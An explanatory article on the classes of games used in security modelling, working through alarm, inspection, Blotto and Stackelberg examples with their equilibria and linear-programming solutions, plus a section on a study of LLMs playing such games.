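# Types of games used in security modelling and how each is solved

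## Players, payoffs and the questions that sort security games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Security decisions are usually of this kind. A company that investigates every suspicious login will catch more intruders but use up its analysts' time. How much it should investigate depends on how often intruders try to get in, which in turn depends on how much the company investigates. Researchers have treated such contests as games for decades. *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) cites work on jamming communication channels that goes back to 1983.

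Security researchers use seven main classes of games: normal form, Stackelberg, Bayesian, stochastic, differential, evolutionary and coalitional. The classes differ in their assumptions about timing, what each side knows, and who or what the players are. Those assumptions affect what counts as a solution.

### What a modeller has to specify

A modeller starts with the players, the parties who make decisions. There are usually two, an attacker and a defender, but players can also include ordinary users and firms deciding whether to warn one another about threats. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 technical papers and found that 76% of the models had only two players.

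Each player has a set of actions, which may be finite (raise an alarm or don't) or continuous (how much to spend, how often to scan). For every combination of actions, the modeller gives each player a number, called the payoff or utility, that measures how good the outcome is for that player. Manshaei and colleagues define it as benefit minus cost. Some modellers count only costs. In *Orbital Escalation* (2026), a model of ransomware attacks on satellites, the defender minimises an expected cost, which is equivalent to maximising a payoff of the opposite sign.

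The traditional definition of a game consists of players, actions and payoffs, but the outcome also depends on the order of moves and the information each player has, so the modeller must specify these too. Collins and colleagues describe the order with a rule that lists which players may change their action at each moment. The list contains every player in simultaneous play and one player at a time in sequential play. Information includes which other players exist, what they can do, what they want, what they have done so far, and the system's current state. Authors often leave some of this unstated, which is a real weakness because the same players with the same payoffs can reach a quite different outcome if one of them sees the other's move.

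### The alarm game

Collins and colleagues give a small example from a 2003 paper by Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar on intrusion detection systems, programs that scan a computer's or network's records for signs of attack. The defender chooses whether to raise an alarm, and the attacker chooses whether to attack or wait. In each cell the defender's payoff comes first and the attacker's second.

| | Attack | Wait |
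|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **No alarm** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the attacker attacks and the defender raises the alarm, the defender loses 1 for responding and the attacker loses 1 for the failed attempt. In a false alarm, the defender still loses 1 and the attacker loses nothing. If there is an attack but no alarm, the defender loses 5 from the breach and the attacker gains 5. If there is neither an attack nor an alarm, both get 0.

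The alarm therefore works rather like insurance, because the defender always loses 1 but never loses 5. The numbers have no units, and Collins and colleagues see no particular real-world justification for making a false alarm exactly one fifth as bad as a breach. The example is good for following the reasoning, but an organisation would be making a mistake if it set its own alarm rate from it.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. Researchers commonly model radio jamming this way because the jammer wants the disruption that the transmitter wants to avoid. The alarm game fits this definition only in its bottom row, where the payoffs in both cells add up to zero. In the top row, they add up to −2 and −1. Both sides do worse when an attack meets an alarm than when nothing happens, so they have a small common interest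 in avoiding that outcome.

### Strategies and solutions

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. If uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of everyone else, then a best response for i is a strategy sᵢ that maximizes uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

In the alarm game, the best responses form a cycle. If the attacker attacks, the defender should raise the alarm, since −1 is better than −5. If the defender raises the alarm, the attacker should wait, since 0 is better than −1. If the attacker waits, the defender should not raise the alarm, since an unneeded alarm lowers the defender's payoff. If there is no alarm, the attacker should attack. So in every cell, one player would do better by switching.

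This is why security models often involve randomness. A pure strategy picks one action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A player's expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs in each cell, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Suppose the defender raises the alarm half the time and the attacker, choosing independently, attacks one time in five. The probability of an attack with the alarm raised is 0.1, of a false alarm 0.4, of a breach 0.1, and of nothing happening 0.4. The defender's expected payoff is −0.1 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0, or −1. The attacker's is −0.1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0, or 0.4.

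The attacker could do much better than that. If the defender raises the alarm half the time, the attacker's best response is always to attack, which earns 2 on average. If the defender raises it nine times in ten, attacking earns −0.4 on average, so the attacker does better to wait.

It isn't always clear what a mixed strategy would mean in practice. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) gives randomised patrols and randomised firewall rules as examples, and a defender can carry out both. An alarm that ignores some suspicious events at random is harder to justify, and Collins and colleagues complain that modellers do not always give reasons for using probabilistic actions.

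A solution concept is a rule that picks out which strategies count as the answer to a game, since knowing each player's best responses doesn't settle this. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing only their own. Collins and colleagues found that 79% of the models they reviewed rely on the Nash equilibrium or an adaptation of it.

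An equilibrium can be bad for every player, so *Orbital Escalation* is too generous in defining it as the optimal solution to a game between rational players. Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019) show this in *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* with the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. In their version, each suspect gets 3 if both stay silent. But each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so at the only equilibrium both confess and get 1.

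### Four questions that separate the classes

Four questions about a model are enough to tell the seven classes apart:

1. Who moves when, and what does each player see before moving?
2. What does each player know about the opponent?
3. Does a state carry over from one move to the next, and does time run in steps or continuously?
4. Are the players individuals, populations, or groups that can make binding agreements?

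The alarm game as it stands is a normal form game, because each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Game theorists call such moves simultaneous even if they happen at different times, as when a defender configures a detector on Monday and an attacker who has learned nothing about the configuration arrives on Friday. If the attacker can instead watch the detector for a month and work out how often it raises the alarm, and the defender cannot change that rate afterwards, the defender has made a commitment and the game becomes a Stackelberg game. (It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where a dominant firm moves first and a rival responds.) The attacker need not see everything. In Stackelberg models of moving target defence, where the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that the attacker's knowledge becomes outdated,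 the attacker typically knows how often each configuration appears but not which one is running now.

The table also assumes that the defender knows what a breach is worth to the attacker. Game theorists call this complete information, meaning that every player knows the others' available actions and payoffs. A real defender may not know whether the intruder is a thief, a foreign intelligence service or a bored student, and the 5 in the table could be very different for each. A Bayesian game represents this uncertainty by giving each player a type, which is private information such as the attacker's aims or skills. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) contains a standard version, in which the types come from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player chooses an action knowing only their own type and without seeing anyone else's choice. Incomplete information is easy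 to confuse with imperfect information, which means not having seen an earlier or simultaneous move. For example, a defender may know exactly what an attacker wants but be unable to see what the attacker is doing.

Nothing in the alarm game carries over from one round to the next, but a breach in a real network leaves the attacker in control of a machine, which changes what both sides can do later. The state is what carries over, such as which machines the attacker controls. Stochastic games usually move from state to state in steps, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the players' actions. In differential games the state changes continuously, and the players' actions determine how fast and in which direction. In FlipIt, two sides compete to control a resource without knowing who holds it. Either side can act at any instant, but Collins and colleagues still treat the game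 as a special case of a stochastic game.

So far each player has been a single decision-maker. An evolutionary game has populations instead, perhaps thousands of firms, some of which share information about threats while others don't. The modeller asks which behaviour will spread and which will die out. A coalitional game allows players to make binding agreements. Iqbal and colleagues explain that the modeller then sets aside individual strategies and works with the value that each possible group can secure for its members. For firms that pool their defences, the problem is how to divide the gains so that none of them wants to leave.

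### Where the sevenfold list comes from

The list of seven classes comes from the review by Collins and colleagues, who add an eighth, "Gestalt" games, for models that chain several games together. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "moving target defense game" and "stealthy game", found 147 papers and kept 80. The papers deal with four problems: tuning intrusion detection systems, resisting advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who enter a chosen system quietly, spread in stages and stay), moving target defence, and sharing threat information. The review's counts for the four problems, added up below, total 79, one fewer than the number of papers.

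| Class | What sets it apart | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal form | Both sides choose without seeing the other's choice | 18 |
| Stackelberg | One side commits, the other observes and responds | 5 |
| Bayesian | Players have private types | 12 |
| Stochastic | A state changes partly by chance | 23, of which 11 are FlipIt |
| Differential | Time and state can both be continuous | 11 |
| Evolutionary | The players are populations | 5 |
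| Coalitional | Players can form groups by agreement | 3 |
| Gestalt | Several games follow one another | 2 |

The list describes the games researchers had used on these problems and isn't derived from a theory of what games are possible. The counts also depend on the search. Stackelberg games look rare here partly because the review leaves out physical security, where researchers have used them to schedule guards and patrols.

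Other surveys divide the field differently. Roy, Ellis and colleagues (2010), in *A survey of game theory as applied to network security*, classified games by whether play is static or dynamic and whether information is complete and perfect. Manshaei and colleagues organised their survey around six areas of security, from the physical layer of networks to cryptography, and noted which game researchers had used for each problem. This helps a reader with a particular problem, but it spreads each kind of game over several chapters. *A review of attacker-defender games*, which covers 127 journal articles, is closer to the four questions above, comparing models by their sequence of moves, number of players, decision variables, objectives and time horizon. Egan, Gautam and Ben-Idris (2025) divide methods broadly into cooperative and non-cooperative, which roughly separates coalitional games from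 the rest.

Zhu's scheme is the tidiest. It classifies games by whether play is static or dynamic and whether information is complete or incomplete, and each of the four combinations calls for its own solution concept. He gives separate headings to three of them but not to static games with incomplete information, such as the Bayesian game in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. The scheme also has no obvious place for populations or coalitions.

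The categories in all of these schemes, including the sevenfold list, can overlap. "Stackelberg" describes the timing of moves and "Bayesian" describes what the players know, so a model can be both. The same game can also be classified or solved in different ways. Collins and colleagues use the alarm game to illustrate normal form games, but in their table of papers they list its source under Stackelberg, with the Nash equilibrium as its solution. They also list one FlipIt paper that uses a solution concept from evolutionary games and another that uses the Stackelberg solution concept.

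Zhu describes a game of deception that is Stackelberg because the defender commits to a policy and the attacker responds to it, stochastic because the system moves between states partly by chance, and Bayesian because both sides have private types. Calling a game Stackelberg specifies who commits and who responds, but the modeller still has to say what each side knows about the other. *Orbital Escalation* wrongly infers that its attacker and defender have perfect information "because" the model is a Stackelberg game.

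## Normal form games, where both sides choose without seeing the other

In a normal form game, each player i has a set of actions Aᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ, and everyone chooses once, without seeing the others' choices.

Let σᵢ be player i's mixed strategy, with uᵢ now standing for the expected payoff. Formally, a combination of strategies σ* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every action aᵢ in Aᵢ,

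uᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ*).

Modellers can test whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium by checking only whether any player would gain by switching to a single action. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so it can't exceed the best of them. A player who mixes in equilibrium must also expect the same payoff from every action they use, because otherwise they would drop the worse ones. Modellers find mixed equilibria by looking for probabilities that make these payoffs equal.

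Collins and colleagues define equilibrium only for pure actions, and their alarm example has none under that definition. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can mix, meaning they choose among their actions with set probabilities.

### Solving the alarm game

Let a be the probability that the defender raises the alarm and t the probability that the attacker attacks. Waiting always earns the attacker 0. Attacking earns −1 with probability a and 5 with probability 1 − a, so its expected payoff is 5 − 6a. The attacker is indifferent when 5 − 6a = 0, so a = 5/6.

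The defender always gets −1 from raising the alarm and expects −5t from not raising it, where t is the probability of an attack. These are equal when t = 1/5. In the only equilibrium, the attacker therefore attacks one time in five, and the defender raises the alarm five times in six. The expected payoffs are −1 for the defender and 0 for the attacker. Four alarms in five are false, and a breach happens one time in thirty.

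The defender's alarm rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs, and the attack rate depends only on the defender's. Suppose a new law raises the attacker's loss on detection from 1 to 2. Attacking now earns 5 − 7a, so the alarm rate falls to 5/7. The attack rate stays the same because the defender's payoffs haven't changed.

| Attacker's loss on detection | Alarm rate | Attack rate | Chance of a breach | Payoffs (defender, attacker) |
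|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1/5 | 1/30 (3.3%) | −1, 0 |
| 2 | 5/7 | 1/5 | 2/35 (5.7%) | −1, 0 |

The harsher penalty leads to more breaches because the defender becomes less vigilant. Reducing attacks would require changing the defender's payoffs. If an alarm lowered the defender's payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, the attack rate would halve to 1/10.

### Do harsher penalties really leave the attack rate alone?

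Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about crime in general, concluding that under a wide variety of conditions a more severe penalty does not affect criminal behaviour at equilibrium. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the mechanism the "strategic incentive effect", in which a player's incentives affect only what the opponent does when both sides try to outsmart each other.

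The argument depends on the defender adjusting how often it raises the alarm. If the defender keeps raising it five times in six after the penalty doubles, attacking earns 5 − 7 × 5/6, or about −0.83, and the attacker does better to stop. Attacks return only if the defender notices that they have stopped and raises the alarm less often. A security team with a strong incentive to save analysts' time might well do that, but a team that runs its detector on the factory settings would not.

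Laboratory evidence goes against the strict prediction. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money over 30 rounds. Half could steal from another participant, and the other half could pay to inspect a potential thief and collect a reward for a detected theft. A theft gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in the mild condition and 25 in the harsh one. The mild condition gives the thief the same payoffs as the attacker in the alarm game, 5 for an undetected theft and −1 for a detected one, so the equilibrium inspection rate is again 5/6. One experiment switched from mild to harsh punishment after 15 rounds, and the other switched from harsh to mild. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

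| | Equilibrium | Mild first | Harsh first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, mild punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, harsh punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, mild punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, harsh punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors did check less often when punishment rose, but the drop was much smaller than it should have been in equilibrium, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker reproduced the pattern in a simulation where chance affected each decision about as much as the player's calculation of gains and losses.

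*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which enforcers didn't reduce detection when fines were higher. It put 675 people into groups of three, in which one member could take money meant for a charity. That person knew the fine but not the chance of detection, which another member set, at a cost, after seeing the fine. Enforcers chose higher detection rates for higher fines when a participant had set the fine deliberately, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. Potential takers expected about the same chance of detection whatever the fine, and they took less often when it was high. This isn't a direct test of the equilibrium in the alarm game, since the enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone and played only once. But it casts doubt on the assumption that enforcers treat punishment as a substitute for vigilance.

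I'd be wary of the unchanged attack rate as a forecast, then, though no one in these experiments was a hacker.

 The defender's half of the result, that inspection falls somewhat as penalties rise, has better support, but only from the earlier experiment.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Game theorists usually treat an equilibrium as a prediction of how the players will end up playing. Collins and colleagues point out that security researchers need it as a prescription, where the defender computes the equilibrium in advance and then plays their part of it. In the alarm game, the defender must therefore know what a breach is worth to the attacker and trust the attacker to play their part too. A defender who raises the alarm five times in six expects −1 if the attacker attacks one time in five, but −1.67 if the attacker attacks every time.

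Zero-sum games don't have this weakness. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. If u is the defender's payoff, p the defender's mixed strategy and q the attacker's, then

max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v.

On the left, the defender picks the mix with the best worst case. On the right, the attacker picks the mix that most limits what the defender can get. Both numbers equal v, the value of the game. A defender who plays the mix on the left expects at least v whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker is confused or has learned the probabilities. In a zero-sum game, these strategies are also exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies.

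The defender can find the strategy with a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives the standard form, which in the present notation is:

- maximise v
- subject to Σᵢ pᵢ u(i, j) ≥ v for every attacker action j
- with Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and every pᵢ ≥ 0.

The program has one constraint for each action the attacker might take, and together these constraints make v the defender's worst case. The attacker's problem is the dual of this program, with one variable for each of the defender's constraints. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) explains that the two programs have the same optimal value, which proves the minimax theorem. When George Dantzig described his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on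 duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his minimax theorem.

Suppose the attacker in the alarm game wants only to hurt the defender, so that the attacker's payoff is the defender's with the sign reversed. In the program, the defender maximises v subject to −a − 5(1 − a) ≥ v if the attacker attacks, and −a ≥ v if the attacker waits. The solution is a = 1 and v = −1, so the defender always raises the alarm and never does worse than −1. This matches the defender's payoff in the original equilibrium, but here it is guaranteed, and the defender can calculate it knowing only their own losses.

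This is why a zero-sum model is safer to prescribe from, but it can be too pessimistic. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, note that assuming an opponent is out to destroy you makes sense in a zero-sum game, where it is the same as assuming the opponent is rational, but seems unreasonable in other games. For example, an attacker who dislikes getting caught would stay away from a detector that always sounds, while the defender would keep incurring losses from false alarms. The guarantee also depends on the losses in the table being correct, and may not hold if the true loss is 50 for a breach or 3 for an alarm.

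### Inspection games

The alarm game is an inspection game, a type that researchers have studied since the 1960s, beginning with arms control. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector verifies that another party, the inspectee, keeps to legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance as well as disarmament.

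In Melvin Dresher's classic version, the inspector has only m inspections to spread over n periods, and the inspectee, who can count the inspections, commits at most one violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general game by working backwards. It treats each period as a small normal form game whose payoffs include the values of the games that may follow.

Take one inspection and one possible violation, which costs the inspector 1 if it succeeds and earns the inspector 1 if it fails. In the last period, an inspector who still has the inspection deters the violation and gets 0, while one who has used it gets −1. With two periods left, the inspector's payoffs are therefore:

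| | Legal behaviour | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect now** | −1 | 1 |
| **Save the inspection** | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector inspects with probability x, the inspector's expected payoff is −x under legal behaviour and 2x − 1 under a violation. These are equal at x = 1/3, which gives a value of −1/3. With three periods left, −1/3 replaces the 0 in the table, and the same calculation gives x = 1/4 and a value of −1/2. Over the three periods, the inspector uses the inspection with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The probability is higher in the last period because detection carries a penalty. If detection ended the game without a penalty, an inspector with m inspections for n periods would choose every set of m periods with equal probability.

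In von Stengel's version, the inspectee may violate several times, for rewards that can differ. The inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the inspectee still plans, so the inspector can follow them without knowing whether a violation succeeded in a period without an inspection. That would be useful in network security, where a defender who skips an audit usually doesn't learn what it would have found. The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the reward at stake.

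Michael Maschler dropped the zero-sum assumption in 1966. A detected violation is often worse for both sides than legal behaviour, because the inspector has failed to deter it. Von Stengel finds that, with such payoffs, each side's equilibrium mix is the one it would use to hold down the opponent's payoff in a zero-sum game. The same is true in the alarm game. Maschler also studied an inspector who can announce a schedule and stick to it, an advantage that Stackelberg games model.

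### Colonel Blotto and the division of forces

A Colonel Blotto game, which goes back to the French mathematician Émile Borel in 1921, is about where to put limited resources. Two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's division. Whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it, and each commander wants to win as many as possible. In a security model, the battlefields might be servers or sites, and the forces might be analysts' hours or money.

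Any fixed division of forces can be beaten by another. Suppose each side has 100 units to divide among three sites. A division of 34, 33 and 33 beats 60, 20 and 20 by winning the second and third sites. But 60, 20 and 20 beats 50, 50 and 0, which in turn beats 34, 33 and 33. As in the alarm game, the best responses form a cycle, so both sides have to randomise. If they can divide their forces as finely as they like, each side should randomise so that the amount at each site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 66.7 units and the total is always 100.

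Brian Roberson solved the Colonel Blotto game for unequal forces in 2006. If the attacker has half the defender's resources and there are at least four equally valuable sites, the attacker leaves each site alone half the time and otherwise has an even chance of winning it. The attacker therefore wins a quarter of the sites on average. A weak attacker should concentrate on a few sites and choose them unpredictably.

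If each side's payoff is its wins minus its losses, the game is zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies to any version with whole units. But the linear program becomes enormous. There are more than four trillion ways to divide 100 units among ten sites, so practical methods work with the amounts at each site instead of listing every division. The rule that the larger force always wins is also a crude description of computer security, where a defender with a large budget can lose because of one overlooked flaw. An attacker who needs only one way into a network also has no reason to try to win the most sites.

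### Finding an equilibrium, and choosing one

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding an equilibrium is harder outside zero-sum games. One method is to guess which actions each side uses and solve the indifference equations, as with the alarm game. That game has only one guess worth trying, but the number of guesses roughly doubles with each action added for a player. The most widely known algorithm, by Lemke and Howson, also takes exponential time on some games.

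Conitzer explains that a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria seems unlikely, because finding even one in a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, roughly because a path with one end must have another, but following the path may take a very long time. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and nobody had found one when Conitzer wrote. Finding an equilibrium with a particular property is harder still. It is NP-complete to decide whether some equilibrium uses a given action, or whether the players' payoffs in some equilibrium add up to more than a given amount.

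This matters when an action is a whole plan, such as a patrol route or a configuration of a hundred machines, but not for a table with two rows.

A game may also have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players should choose. This does no harm in a zero-sum game, because every equilibrium has the same value, and if the defender plays their part of one while the attacker plays their part of another, the result is still an equilibrium. Conitzer reports that the equilibria of many "security games", in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker chooses one to attack, can be combined in the same way. When the players are all defenders, a poor choice of equilibrium can leave them much worse off.

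### Defenders who depend on one another

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal introduced interdependent security games in 2003. In one of their main examples, an airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that didn't screen it. Connected computer networks have the same problem.

Suppose two firms each face a loss of 100 from a breach. A firm without protection has a 0.2 chance of a direct breach. If the other firm has no protection, an attack also has a 0.1 chance of spreading from it. Protection costs 19 and stops direct breaches, but not attacks that spread from the other firm. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

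The table gives each firm's expected costs, so lower numbers are better. If both firms protect themselves, each pays 19. If only one does, it pays 19 and expects to lose 10 through the other firm, for a total of 29, while the other firm expects to lose 20. If neither does, each expects to lose 20 directly. In the 80% of cases where a firm has no direct breach, it also expects to lose 10 through the other firm, which brings its total expected cost to 28.

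| | Firm B protects | Firm B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A protects** | 19, 19 | 29, 20 |
| **Firm A doesn't** | 20, 29 | 28, 28 |

If B protects itself, A should too, since that costs A 19 rather than 20. If B doesn't, A shouldn't either, since staying unprotected costs A 28 rather than 29. "All protect" and "none protect" are both equilibria, although the second costs each firm 9 more. In a third equilibrium, each firm protects itself with probability 1/2, but this equilibrium is fragile because a firm that thinks the other is even slightly more likely than not to protect itself should protect itself too.

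Protection is worth less beside an unprotected neighbour because the firm may suffer the loss anyway. A firm should buy protection if the price is below 18 and not if it is above 20. Between those prices, its decision depends on what it expects the other firm to do. So a subsidy of slightly more than 1, paid to firm A alone, makes protection A's best choice whatever B does. B then buys protection at the full price. Kunreuther and Heal called this tipping. A regulator can't use the Nash equilibrium to predict which outcome will occur, but can use it to see how small an intervention may move the firms from the bad outcome to the good one.

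### Language models as players

The players in all these games are supposed to calculate well, and some of them may soon be AI systems. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models play as the theory prescribes. They report results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, though their methods section lists Gemini 1.5 in place of Claude. They had the models play two games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, with instructions to be either "cooperative" or "selfish", and ran each set-up ten times.

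In the first game, a one-shot zero-sum game, the first agent wins if both choose the same option and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each agent chooses at random with equal probabilities, and the average payoff is 0. The models didn't do this consistently. When both agents had instructions to cooperate, they tended to choose different options, so the first agent usually lost. Some models made nearly the same choice in every run in one language but varied it in another.

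The second game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent received 6 penalty points per round if both defected and 2 if both cooperated. The models mostly defected, as in the equilibrium of the one-round game, but there were large exceptions. Two cooperative Claude agents had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages. Models generally cooperated more in English, and more when they didn't know how many rounds there would be. The second tendency fits the theory, since a known last round removes the reason to build trust.

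Proverbio and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should test models carefully before using them in security, but the experiment has less to do with security than its title suggests. The agents had neutral names, and the prompts never mentioned attack or defence. The prompts also told the models to output only their choice, which left no room for written reasoning. The researchers ran the models at different temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, so differences between models may partly be due to this setting. They also count low variation between runs as a sign of stability, but when the solution to a game is to choose by coin toss, a player who always makes the same choice is easy to beat. All four models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The sensitivity to language would be worth testing again, because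 an attacker could choose which language to use.

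## Stackelberg games, where the defender commits and the attacker observes

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and then chooses a best response. In security models the leader is usually the defender, who has to set up guards, patrols or detectors before anyone attacks.

Conitzer stresses that the leader, here the defender, must be unable to back out. If the defender only announces a strategy and would gain by dropping it later, the attacker has no reason to believe the announcement. An attacker who faces a mixed strategy learns only the probabilities of the defender's actions, not which action the defender will take, as in moving target defence.

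### The alarm game with a committed defender

Suppose the defender in the alarm game fixes the probability a of raising the alarm, and the attacker observes it. Attacking earns 5 − 6a and waiting earns 0, so the attacker attacks if a is below 5/6 and waits if it is above. If the attacker waits, the defender's expected payoff is −a because of false alarms. The defender therefore wants the lowest alarm rate that deters the attacker, which is 5/6. This gives the defender −5/6, compared with −1 in the Nash equilibrium.

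The alarm rate is the same in both solutions, but the attacker attacks one time in five in the Nash equilibrium and never in the Stackelberg solution. Every alarm in the Stackelberg solution is therefore false. A defender who expected no attacks would normally stop raising the alarm, but this one can't because it has committed to the alarm rate.

Commitment also changes the effect of harsher penalties. If the attacker's loss on detection rises from 1 to 2, the defender can lower the alarm rate to 5/7 without attracting attacks, for a payoff of −5/7 (about −0.71). In the Nash equilibrium, the same change left the defender's payoff at −1 and led to more breaches.

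The defender has to keep each random draw hidden. An attacker who could see whether the alarm was on would attack whenever it was off, and the defender's expected payoff would be −5/3. Conitzer notes that choosing at random which single action to commit to is never better than committing to the best one. In the alarm game, the best single action is to raise the alarm, which gives the defender a payoff of −1.

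### Strong and weak equilibrium

At an alarm rate of exactly 5/6, the attacker is indifferent between waiting and attacking. The defender gets −5/6 if the attacker waits and −5/3 if the attacker attacks, so the definition of the solution has to include a rule for ties.

Let L(x, y) be the leader's expected payoff when the leader commits to x and the follower plays y, and let B(x) be the follower's best responses to x. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader solves

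max over x of max over y in B(x) of L(x, y).

In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader, who solves

max over x of min over y in B(x) of L(x, y).

The max-min formula that Collins and colleagues give for the Stackelberg equilibrium is the weak form, but most security research uses the strong form. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, explain that this is mainly because a weak equilibrium may not exist. The alarm game doesn't have one. Any rate above 5/6 deters the attacker, and the defender does better as the rate gets closer to 5/6. A rate of 0.84 gives the defender −0.84, and a rate of 0.834 gives −0.834. But at exactly 5/6 the pessimistic payoff drops to −5/3. There is no lowest rate above 5/6, so there is no best commitment. This problem can't arise if the leader must choose one of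 finitely many actions without mixing, but the leader then loses any benefit from mixing.

The usual justification for assuming that an indifferent attacker chooses the option the defender prefers is that the defender can remove the indifference. Raising the alarm slightly more often makes waiting strictly better for the attacker and leaves the defender only very slightly worse off. The defender can therefore get as close to −5/6 as they like without relying on the assumption.

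The assumption that ties are resolved in the leader's favour is harder to defend with several followers. A single indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing what suits the leader, but several followers play a game among themselves, which may have many equilibria that they value differently. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) therefore has the leader plan for whichever of these equilibria is worst for the leader.

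### One linear program for each reply

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best mixed strategy to commit to. Because the follower always has a single action among their best responses, the leader can consider the follower's actions one at a time. For each action j, the leader finds the best mix that would make the follower willing to choose j. If L(i, j) and F(i, j) are the leader's and follower's payoffs, the linear program is:

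- maximise Σᵢ pᵢ L(i, j)
- subject to Σᵢ pᵢ F(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ F(i, k) for every follower action k
- with Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and every pᵢ ≥ 0.

Some of these programs may have no solution, because some actions are never a best response. The leader solves the rest and uses the mixed strategy with the highest payoff.

The alarm game needs two programs. If the defender wants the attacker to wait, the first program maximises −a subject to 5 − 6a ≤ 0, which gives a = 5/6 and a payoff of −5/6. If the defender wants the attacker to attack, the second program maximises −5 + 4a subject to 5 − 6a ≥ 0, which also gives a = 5/6 but a payoff of −5/3. The defender picks the first solution because its payoff is higher. Both solutions have the same alarm rate and differ only in how the attacker breaks the tie.

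This method takes polynomial time, so it avoids the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium outside zero-sum games. Treating each possible mix as a separate first move in a sequential game would instead give the defender infinitely many first moves.

In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) merged the separate programs into one, with a variable for the probability of each pair of actions. They interpret this as the leader drawing a pair at random, playing one action and recommending the other to the follower. The constraints ensure that the follower does best by accepting the recommendation. There is always an optimal solution that recommends only one action, so the leader is in effect committing to an ordinary mixed strategy. The merged program was usually much faster than the separate ones on games with 50 actions per player, but it seemed to scale less well.

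### Why commitment doesn't hurt

The merged program also gives a short proof that commitment is at least as good for the leader as any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions and recommends one to each player, and both must want to follow. The program that finds the leader's best correlated equilibrium is Conitzer and Korzhyk's with extra constraints to ensure that the leader wants to follow. A committed leader doesn't need those constraints, and removing constraints can't lower a maximum. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the result covers Nash equilibria too.

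By committing, the leader can do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the leader commits to their equilibrium strategy, every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is a best response. The follower then chooses the best response that gives the leader the highest payoff, which is at least the leader's average payoff over the actions used in the equilibrium.

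*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) first presented the result, and it doesn't assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Without that assumption, the leader's payoff may lie anywhere in a range, but that range compares favourably with the range of Nash equilibrium payoffs.

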